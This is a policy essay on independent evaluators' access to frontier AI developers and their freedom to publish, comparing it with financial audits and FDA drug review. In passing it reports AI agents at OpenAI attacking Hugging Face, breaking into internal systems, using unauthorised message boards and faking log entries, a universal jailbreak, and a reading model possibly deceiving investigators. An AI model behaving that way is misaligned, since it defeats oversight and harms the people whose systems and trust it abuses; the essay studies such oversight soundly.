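For years, EY approved false accounts at Wirecard, a German payments company, even though it had a legal right to information and the power to withhold its opinion. German law gives auditors rights much like those in section 499. Wirecard reported large profits from partner firms in Asia that supposedly processed payments on its behalf. It said the cash from this business was in bank accounts managed by a trustee. When an auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance, the bank should reply directly to the auditor so that the client cannot alter the answer. For the 2016 to 2018 accounts, EY relied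 on documents from the trustee and Wirecard and did not get confirmation from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money.

When EY finally pressed for proof of Wirecard's 2019 balances, the two Philippine banks named in the documents said the documents were false. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The money turned out not to exist. Lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if Wirecard did not publish audited accounts by the next day, and it filed for insolvency within a week. EY's power to refuse to approve the accounts ended the fraud as soon as EY used it. A German parliamentary committee of inquiry reported in June 2021. Martin Wambach, an auditor it appointed to examine EY's files, found that the firm had missed signs of fraud and relied on managers' assurances about important matters. EY's right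 to see Wirecard's documents had been of little use, because the evidence that mattered was at the banks.

Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, is a different kind of failure, since nobody accuses the FDA of having had too little data. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in March 2019 after an early analysis suggested that they would fail. With more data, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, and the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval.

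In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on the new ground that it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities", and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in one year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for most patients outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

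Deep access tends to bring close contact, and an embedded evaluator would talk to a developer's staff more often than the FDA's reviewers talked to Biogen. But critics of the Aduhelm decision could argue their case in detail because the FDA had published the dissenting statistician's analysis. If only one evaluator sees the evidence and misjudges it, outsiders can't make that kind of argument.

### Degrees of access to a model

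"Access" to an AI model can mean anything from typing questions into it to reading the company's internal messages about it. The table lists the kinds of access from shallowest to deepest. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves, and checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can check | What it still takes on trust |
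|---|---|---|
| The model as the public will use it | How the model treats ordinary users | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | What the model can do; some signs that it is holding back | That the company will release the same model |
| Checkpoints and training records | When a behaviour appeared, and whether training rewarded it | That the records are complete |
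| Weights | What happens inside the model; whether more training brings out hidden abilities | That the company uses the model as it claims |
| Internal logs, documents and staff | Whether the company follows its own rules | Less than in any other row, if the evaluator picks what to look at |

By late 2025 some evaluators had the kinds of access in the middle of this table. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early checkpoints, models without safeguards and, in several cases, the model's reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI granted each deeper kind of access only when it agreed that an evaluation needed it. For one set of tests, it asked outsiders to review its method instead of running the tests themselves, because few organisations outside the large developers had the equipment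 to run them. Even with full access, an evaluator may lack the computing power to use it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, the examiner sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. Relevant evidence would include how the company allocates its computing power, how its managers made safety decisions, and what staff say in interviews. EY's audits of Wirecard would have ranked low on such a scale, however many documents EY had collected, because the client was involved in supplying nearly all of them.

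### Six days at OpenAI

The best public record of how access works in practice comes from the inquiry into OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, carried out the inquiry on OpenAI's premises. They set out the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

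The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The scope also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and of its internal investigation. OpenAI added a question about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question suited OpenAI, but anyone who suspects that AI scares come from contrived tests would also want it answered.

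OpenAI planned the visit to last two days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators flagged gaps in the data, according to Reuters, and on a third visit they received 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for every agent that had touched the main message board, so the selection depended much less on judgements of relevance. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, much as an auditor traces a sample of entries. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They spent six days on site and revised the report heavily after each return visit. If the inquiry had ended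 on schedule, they would have had only the smaller set.

Even then, the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. They noticed no edits to the transcripts they received, but otherwise had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had edited them before handing them over.

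The volume of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

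### The November agreements

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November, and the table lists their tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

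| Evaluator | Task | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that the company's tests may have missed; later, a test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run; terms of the monitoring test still under discussion |
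| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough; in 2027, how it uses the results to decide on release | Access to match the task |

Apollo can see relevant code and training data and can query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo still has less access than an employee, who is not confined to agreed questions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff at all. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its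 team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

OpenAI argues in its defence that no standards exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. A narrow scope also lets readers judge whether Apollo has answered the four claims it will test, one of which is that training did not reward models for subverting their controls. But readers will learn nothing about models and periods outside the agreement. METR has better terms because it can follow a lead anywhere in the chosen run. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo itself holds that independent evaluation requires access like an employee's, including to data and logs that a developer would rather not show.

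### Staff who talk to evaluators

Access to staff is of little use if they are afraid to speak. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that the company told him, orally and without details, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, to which she still had access from earlier work.

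OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns. It says an investigation found a "significant breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they have not seen it in writing, so an outsider cannot tell who is right.

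The dispute would matter even if OpenAI were entirely in the right, because its remaining staff now have to guess when cooperation becomes misconduct. Section 499 requires employees of British companies to answer an auditor's questions. OpenAI's researchers had only company policy to go by, and the company interprets that policy. The list of approved staff in the Apollo agreement may protect the people on it, but it doesn't protect other engineers who notice something wrong, and auditors and inspectors have often learned the most from people like that.

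### Governments ask too

Government testers also depend on companies to give them access, and to give it in time. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats them across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version before release, so the public had only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked. A drug company that changed a drug's formula after the last trial would have to show the FDA that the new version worked as well as the old one.

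Another government can also block a tester's access. For a time in 2026 the United States blocked the UK institute's early access to new models, and it lifted the block in October. The institute is among the most experienced testers, but British law gives it no right of access to models in California.

### What the law now compels

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access for this through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever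 is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Commission holds these powers in reserve. They do not give anyone a daily presence inside a developer, and companies do not need the Commission's approval before a release. The powers apply mainly to models on the European market. It is unclear how far they cover a model that a company uses only internally, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

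Illinois has passed SB 315, which will require large developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. A federal under secretary would license "independent verification organizations", and each very large developer would have to retain one for continuing assessment and give it access to unredacted material, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. According to PolicyRisk, "very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI, so the requirement would apply to only a handful of companies.

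The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after that. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, in this case on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI supports the plan for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form AI legislation would take.

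Both supporters and critics have found gaps in the bill. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, likes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but objects that officials could not press a company to close a known gap until a catastrophe was imminent. Developers would also pick their own verifier from the licensed list, so much of the problem with Andersen's auditing of Enron would remain.

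*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight starts too late unless companies have kept records as events happened. The Hugging Face inquiry supports this. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its time and computing limits. Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity, and about 7% contained entries the agents had faked. American law has required listed companies to keep accurate books since 1977, and auditors rely on that duty. A right of access to AI companies would need a similar duty to keep tamper-proof logs of what models do in training and internal use.

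### Access without a licence

Most opponents of AI regulation object less to inspection than to licensing. They fear delay, political favouritism and rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The law could mandate access without licensing, as it already does in financial auditing. No official approves a company's business plan, and a company may keep trading even if its auditor doubts it will survive the year. The law requires only that an outsider with full access examines the accounts and that the public can read the outsider's opinion.

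Each very large AI developer would have to publish an independent report at fixed intervals and after any serious incident. An evaluator that did not get the evidence it asked for would have to say so at the top. The hard part is making the consequences of such a statement serious enough that developers cooperate. Fines would help. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which is about 7% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion threshold and much less for one several times that size. Stock exchanges could do more by requiring listed AI developers to file, alongside their accounts, a report from an evaluator that got the evidence it asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, and the threat of delisting has worked on Chinese regulators. Governments could also refuse to buy from developers that turn evaluators away.

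None of this would stop a privately held company that was willing to pay the fines, and it would not reach foreign developers that do without Western investors and government customers. A licence would stop more of them, but one required only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which took place during a test, before the main model was released. The FDA's power to hold up a trial is a closer parallel, and a country could adopt a similar power for the riskiest training runs without licensing every release. On the evidence so far, mandated access is worth having even without a licence, and the case for a licence depends on what the evaluators find.

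Mandated access would give people who suspect a cover-up less reason to wonder what a company had withheld. It could also help people who suspect exaggeration, if a sceptical evaluator had that access, because the transcripts behind an alarming finding also contain details that might show it is less serious than it seems.

### Secrets and security

Developers fear that evaluators will carry valuable methods to their rivals. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluation teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. Such a bar is reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, the few qualified evaluators would soon run out. Observers may protect secrets, but they would also make it almost impossible to get honest answers from a nervous engineer.

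Other fields manage the risk of leaks while still giving examiners access. EY audits the competitors Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, and relies on separate teams and a professional duty of confidentiality. The FDA holds the manufacturing details of rival drugs, and its staff commit a crime if they leak trade secrets. But an AI training method is easier to steal than a factory process, because an expert can remember the idea. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items only to a few members of the team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise what is too sensitive to share, which looks less promising after the investigators' troubles with GPT-5.6 Sol.

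The security objection to mandated access is that the weights could be stolen, which would give a criminal or a hostile state the model without its safeguards. Evaluators seldom need their own copy. They can run tests on the company's machines under the same controls as its staff, which adds roughly the same risk as hiring a few more senior researchers. Background checks and logging would reduce that risk further. The objection is much stronger against sending weights to an outside laboratory, and evaluators should not insist on that when on-site work is enough.

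An evaluator needs some of the information that a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, to explain why the model misbehaves. The FDA sees everything and then argues about what to publish. Under the Apollo agreement, OpenAI can withhold an item as a trade secret, and nobody outside the company can inspect it to check the claim. Courts let a judge read disputed documents in private, and a law on access could give a regulator the same job.

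## Who decides what the tester may publish

A company that has opened its records to an examiner still has a strong interest in what the report says. In financial auditing, professional standards set most of the report's wording in advance, so the client has little to bargain over.

### Four opinions

Auditing standards prescribe an audit report's headings and many of its sentences, so the auditor mainly has to choose among four opinions. The choice depends on whether the problem is an error or a lack of evidence, and on how much of the accounts it affects.

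| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | Enough evidence and no material error | The accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" |
| Qualified | A material error or a gap in the evidence, confined to one part of the accounts | The accounts are fair "except for" the matter described |
| Adverse | Material errors throughout the accounts | The accounts do not present the company's position fairly |
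| Disclaimer | Gaps in the evidence that could affect the accounts as a whole | The auditor does not express an opinion |

An auditor who gives anything other than a clean opinion must explain why in the same report. The client can dispute the explanation but can't delete it. Usually the client fixes the problem before publication, by correcting the accounts or finding the missing records, so investors rarely see a qualified opinion on a large listed company. US companies have a particular reason to do this because the Securities and Exchange Commission rejects accounts even when the auditor has only qualified its opinion for lack of evidence.

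An auditor's disclaimer of opinion has much less effect when nobody acts on it. Auditors disclaimed an opinion on the US Department of Defense's accounts every year from 2018 to 2024, largely because the department could not document what it owned, and Congress kept funding it. Congress has set a 2028 deadline for a clean opinion.

Standard wording also tells readers very little about a particular company. After years of complaints from investors, the PCAOB decided in 2017 that auditors of larger companies must also describe "critical audit matters", the matters that required their hardest judgements. Under its standard, auditors need not reveal facts the company has kept private unless they judge that readers need them to understand why a matter was hard or how the auditor dealt with it.

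The auditor's working papers stay private, so investors have to trust most of the evidence without seeing it. They have some reason to trust it, because PCAOB inspectors can read the papers.

### What the FDA publishes

The FDA lets outsiders read much more of the reasoning. Under a 2007 law, it must post its main review documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. These include a summary that records disagreements among the reviewers, and between them and the company, and how the agency resolved them. The law also treats a finished scientific review as the work of the reviewer who wrote it and forbids managers to alter it. The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publication. The company can object and sue, but the agency decides what to remove.

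For many years the FDA kept its reasons for rejecting a drug secret, so the public had only the company's account. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), most of them FDA staff, compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. The FDA began publishing such letters in 2025.

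### Olivieri and Apotex

Drug companies have had more control over the researchers who run their trials. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, tested deferiprone with support from the drug maker Apotex. The drug removes the excess iron that builds up in people who need regular blood transfusions. Her 1993 contract for one of the trials required her to keep the results secret until a year after the trial ended, unless Apotex agreed to release them.

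In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed her reading of the data. The hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the patients. In May, Apotex ended the Toronto trials and threatened to sue her if she disclosed her findings. She told her patients anyway, and in 1998 she and her colleagues published the results, with a warning that the drug might scar the liver.

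The hospital gave her little support and in January 1999 removed her as head of her programme, though it partly reversed the decision within weeks. The University of Toronto, where she also worked, had been discussing a large donation from Apotex. In 2001 an independent inquiry commissioned by Canada's association of university teachers found that neither institution had defended her properly. Scientists still disagreed about the liver damage. European regulators had approved deferiprone in 1999, and the FDA approved it in 2011, both for patients whom the standard treatment did not suit. But the contract would have kept her warning from patients and other specialists whether or not it was right, and they could debate it only because she spoke out.

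In September 2001 the editors of the leading medical journals announced that they would not review or publish a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They also reserved the right to require authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data. Drug companies need these journals to persuade doctors, so a refusal to publish could hurt them considerably.

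Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, asked administrators at 107 US medical schools which contract terms they would accept. More than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise the researchers' article or decide whether to publish it. They agreed much less about other forms of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the article, 24% would let it insert its own statistical analysis, and 41% would let it bar researchers from sharing the data with others after the trial. These are the administrators' stated policies, and the contracts they signed may have given sponsors more control.

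Readers usually couldn't know about such terms. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined 44 Danish trial plans from the mid-1990s. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the article, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. Sponsors and researchers could still leave out results they didn't like, and that problem needed a separate remedy, pre-registration.

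### The October talks

METR avoids the fault in the Danish articles by printing a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts on Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

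But AI evaluators have no counterpart to the journal editors, who could impose one rule on every sponsor, so each evaluator negotiates its own terms. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but here the confidential information may be the finding itself, which would let the developer block its publication.

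Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, but that those it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said that it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval of the full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic set out on 15 October. Evaluators at the lowest level, where SecureBio started, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require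 only "narrowly defined" redactions.

This is a large improvement on METR's earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers would never have heard of a review it had vetoed.

A company can also influence a report without using any formal power. METR and Redwood revised the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also told readers that their drafting and redaction decisions took account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. Olivieri's contract named the information she had to keep secret, but readers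 can't tell when an evaluator has softened a sentence to protect future access unless the evaluator discloses the pressure, as METR and Redwood did.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published two reports on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). If it is, each model could help build the next one sooner, and dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone is ready for them. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said this project had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than in the October terms.

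METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal test scores, records of computing power and staff numbers, and data on how much Anthropic uses its own models. They also held about fifteen interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

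METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times, and some of its team disagreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many standard tests. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores climbed about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.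 The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models are.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up but stressed that it was unsure, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR sensibly gave these answers little weight, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

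METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and tell readers that these conclusions depended on redacted material. It also printed a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods, as opposed to more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said it had seen no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic within a year, but that it had changed its mind several times as it learned more.

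People who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it disagree most about those bottlenecks. Because of the redactions, sceptics who think that experiments or data will soon run short can't check whether METR missed something, and readers who fear a runaway process can't check whether the evidence is more worrying than METR's cautious summary. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it could publish. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

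METR disclosed other limits. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check concerned how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

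### The public report and the private one

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote privately that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

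Anthropic's doubt about which side of the line it was on matters more than the trivial gap between 1.97 and 2, and only someone who had read both versions could have known that Anthropic had left that doubt out. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, but it agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

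Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, but Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the evidence, still decided how much of it the public would see.

### Anthropic's reasons

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a trade-off, said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

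The argument about the roadmap is serious because a faster race among AI developers could endanger everyone, whereas a drug company's rivals can't hurt patients in its trial by reading the results. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold almost any detail that would help a rival, so readers can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. McCandlish's argument is strongest for the methods themselves and weaker for a rough estimate of the contribution of better methods, because a competitor would learn from the estimate where to look but not what to do.

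Someone other than Anthropic could apply that distinction, as the FDA does when it decides what counts as a trade secret. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. A congressional committee can take evidence in private, although few of its members would be able to assess 100 pages on algorithmic progress. Developers and evaluators could also agree on a date when each redaction expires. Medical schools commonly let a sponsor delay an article for a month or two to apply for patents, but not indefinitely. The details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be much less useful to its rivals by 2028.

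### What Apollo may print

Mowshowitz quotes the terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for working against their developer and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. Each will include the questions Apollo could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can judge for themselves.

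This is better than the terms Olivieri signed. But the ban on redacting unfavourable findings is hard to enforce, because a finding about a training method is also confidential information about that method. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably more useful, because OpenAI would have to expect an embarrassing statement in place of any evidence it removed.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Part of this is ordinary good practice. Auditors also look for documents to back up what staff tell them, and they have managers confirm important statements in a signed letter. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion.

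But an auditor does not need the managers' permission to use what a clerk said. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer's warning without documents has to go to OpenAI for attestation, which may reveal who gave it. After the dismissals in October, some engineers will probably keep quiet. It would be safer if Apollo could report that a member of staff had told it something it could not confirm, without giving the name or identifying details.

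### A standard opinion for AI

Readers need to know what an evaluator concluded, how well the evidence supports it and who removed what. They now have to piece this together from summaries, footnotes and social media posts. Evaluators could provide it in a standard opinion with set wording, as auditors do, but the four audit opinions would not be enough.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion, since it relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A single verdict of "supported" would have hidden the weakness of the report's evidence, and "not supported" would have suggested a danger that METR did not find.

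So the opinion would quote the developer's claim word for word and answer three questions about it:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is the claim right? | Supported; supported except for a stated matter; contradicted; unable to conclude because the developer withheld evidence; unable to conclude because no available test can settle it |
| Does the developer's public report establish it? | Yes; in part; no |
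| Can readers check the evaluator's answer? | Yes; in part; no, because it depends on redacted evidence |

METR's answers for the February claim would have been "supported" and "no". Its finding on whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold comes closest to "unable to conclude". An evaluator that called a model dangerous would have to fill in the same lines, so an alarming result based on hidden evidence would also carry a warning.

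The distinction between the form's two versions of "unable to conclude" matters. Without it, people who suspect a cover-up would take the phrase as proof, and people who think the dangers are exaggerated would take it as a sign that the evaluators had found nothing. A developer that withheld evidence could also blame the lack of a conclusion on immature science.

Evaluators may hesitate to use the harsher wordings. Auditors do, even though a standard tells them when to warn that a client may not survive the year. Carson, Fargher and colleagues (2013) reviewed the research on these warnings and reported that close to half of the US companies that went bankrupt had not received one. An evaluator that needs the developer's invitation has even more reason to soften its conclusions. A written rule would help if it removed some of the choice, for example by listing the evidence that each kind of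 claim requires and obliging the evaluator to answer "unable to conclude" if any was missing. The evaluator could then tell the developer, as auditors tell clients, that the standard left it no alternative. AEF-1 would be a natural place for such a list.

A reader who trusts neither the developer nor the evaluator would still need someone to check the evaluator's judgement. A fixed form makes it easier to compare two opinions on the same claim. An evaluator known to doubt the dangers could read the unredacted report under the same duty of confidence and fill in its own three answers. If both evaluators chose "supported", their agreement would be informative even to readers who saw none of the evidence. If they disagreed, readers would at least learn on which question. The form should also record disagreements within a team, as the FDA's summaries do. METR disclosed that its staff had disagreed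 about Anthropic, and the dissenters could have signed their own answers.

The form works only for claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Accounting rules define profit, but nobody has agreed what "very low risk" means, so two honest evaluators could give different answers about the same model because they interpret the phrase differently. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a better claim if the developer also states what it is measuring and how.

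## Rotation and cooling-off periods

Even an evaluator with good access and publication terms may go easy on a company after working with it for years, or if one of the evaluator's staff hopes to work there. Financial auditing has three rules to guard against this, which limit how long one partner may lead a company's audit, how long one firm may keep a client, and how soon an auditor may take a senior finance job at a company they have audited.

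| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Change of lead partner | After five years; the partner then stays away for five | After seven years; the partner then stays away for three |
| Change of audit firm | No rule | After ten years. Countries may allow 20 if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly |
| Wait before a senior finance post at the client | One year | One year, or two for the leading partners |

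The American rules come from sections 203 and 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the European ones from 2014 legislation that covers listed companies, banks and insurers. Section 206 bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's new finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

### For and against a newcomer

An auditor who has accepted a client's treatment of a deal for eight years will find it hard to object in the ninth, because objecting means admitting eight earlier mistakes. A new auditor can object without admitting any. Rotation may also improve the departing auditor's work, because they know a successor will soon read the files.

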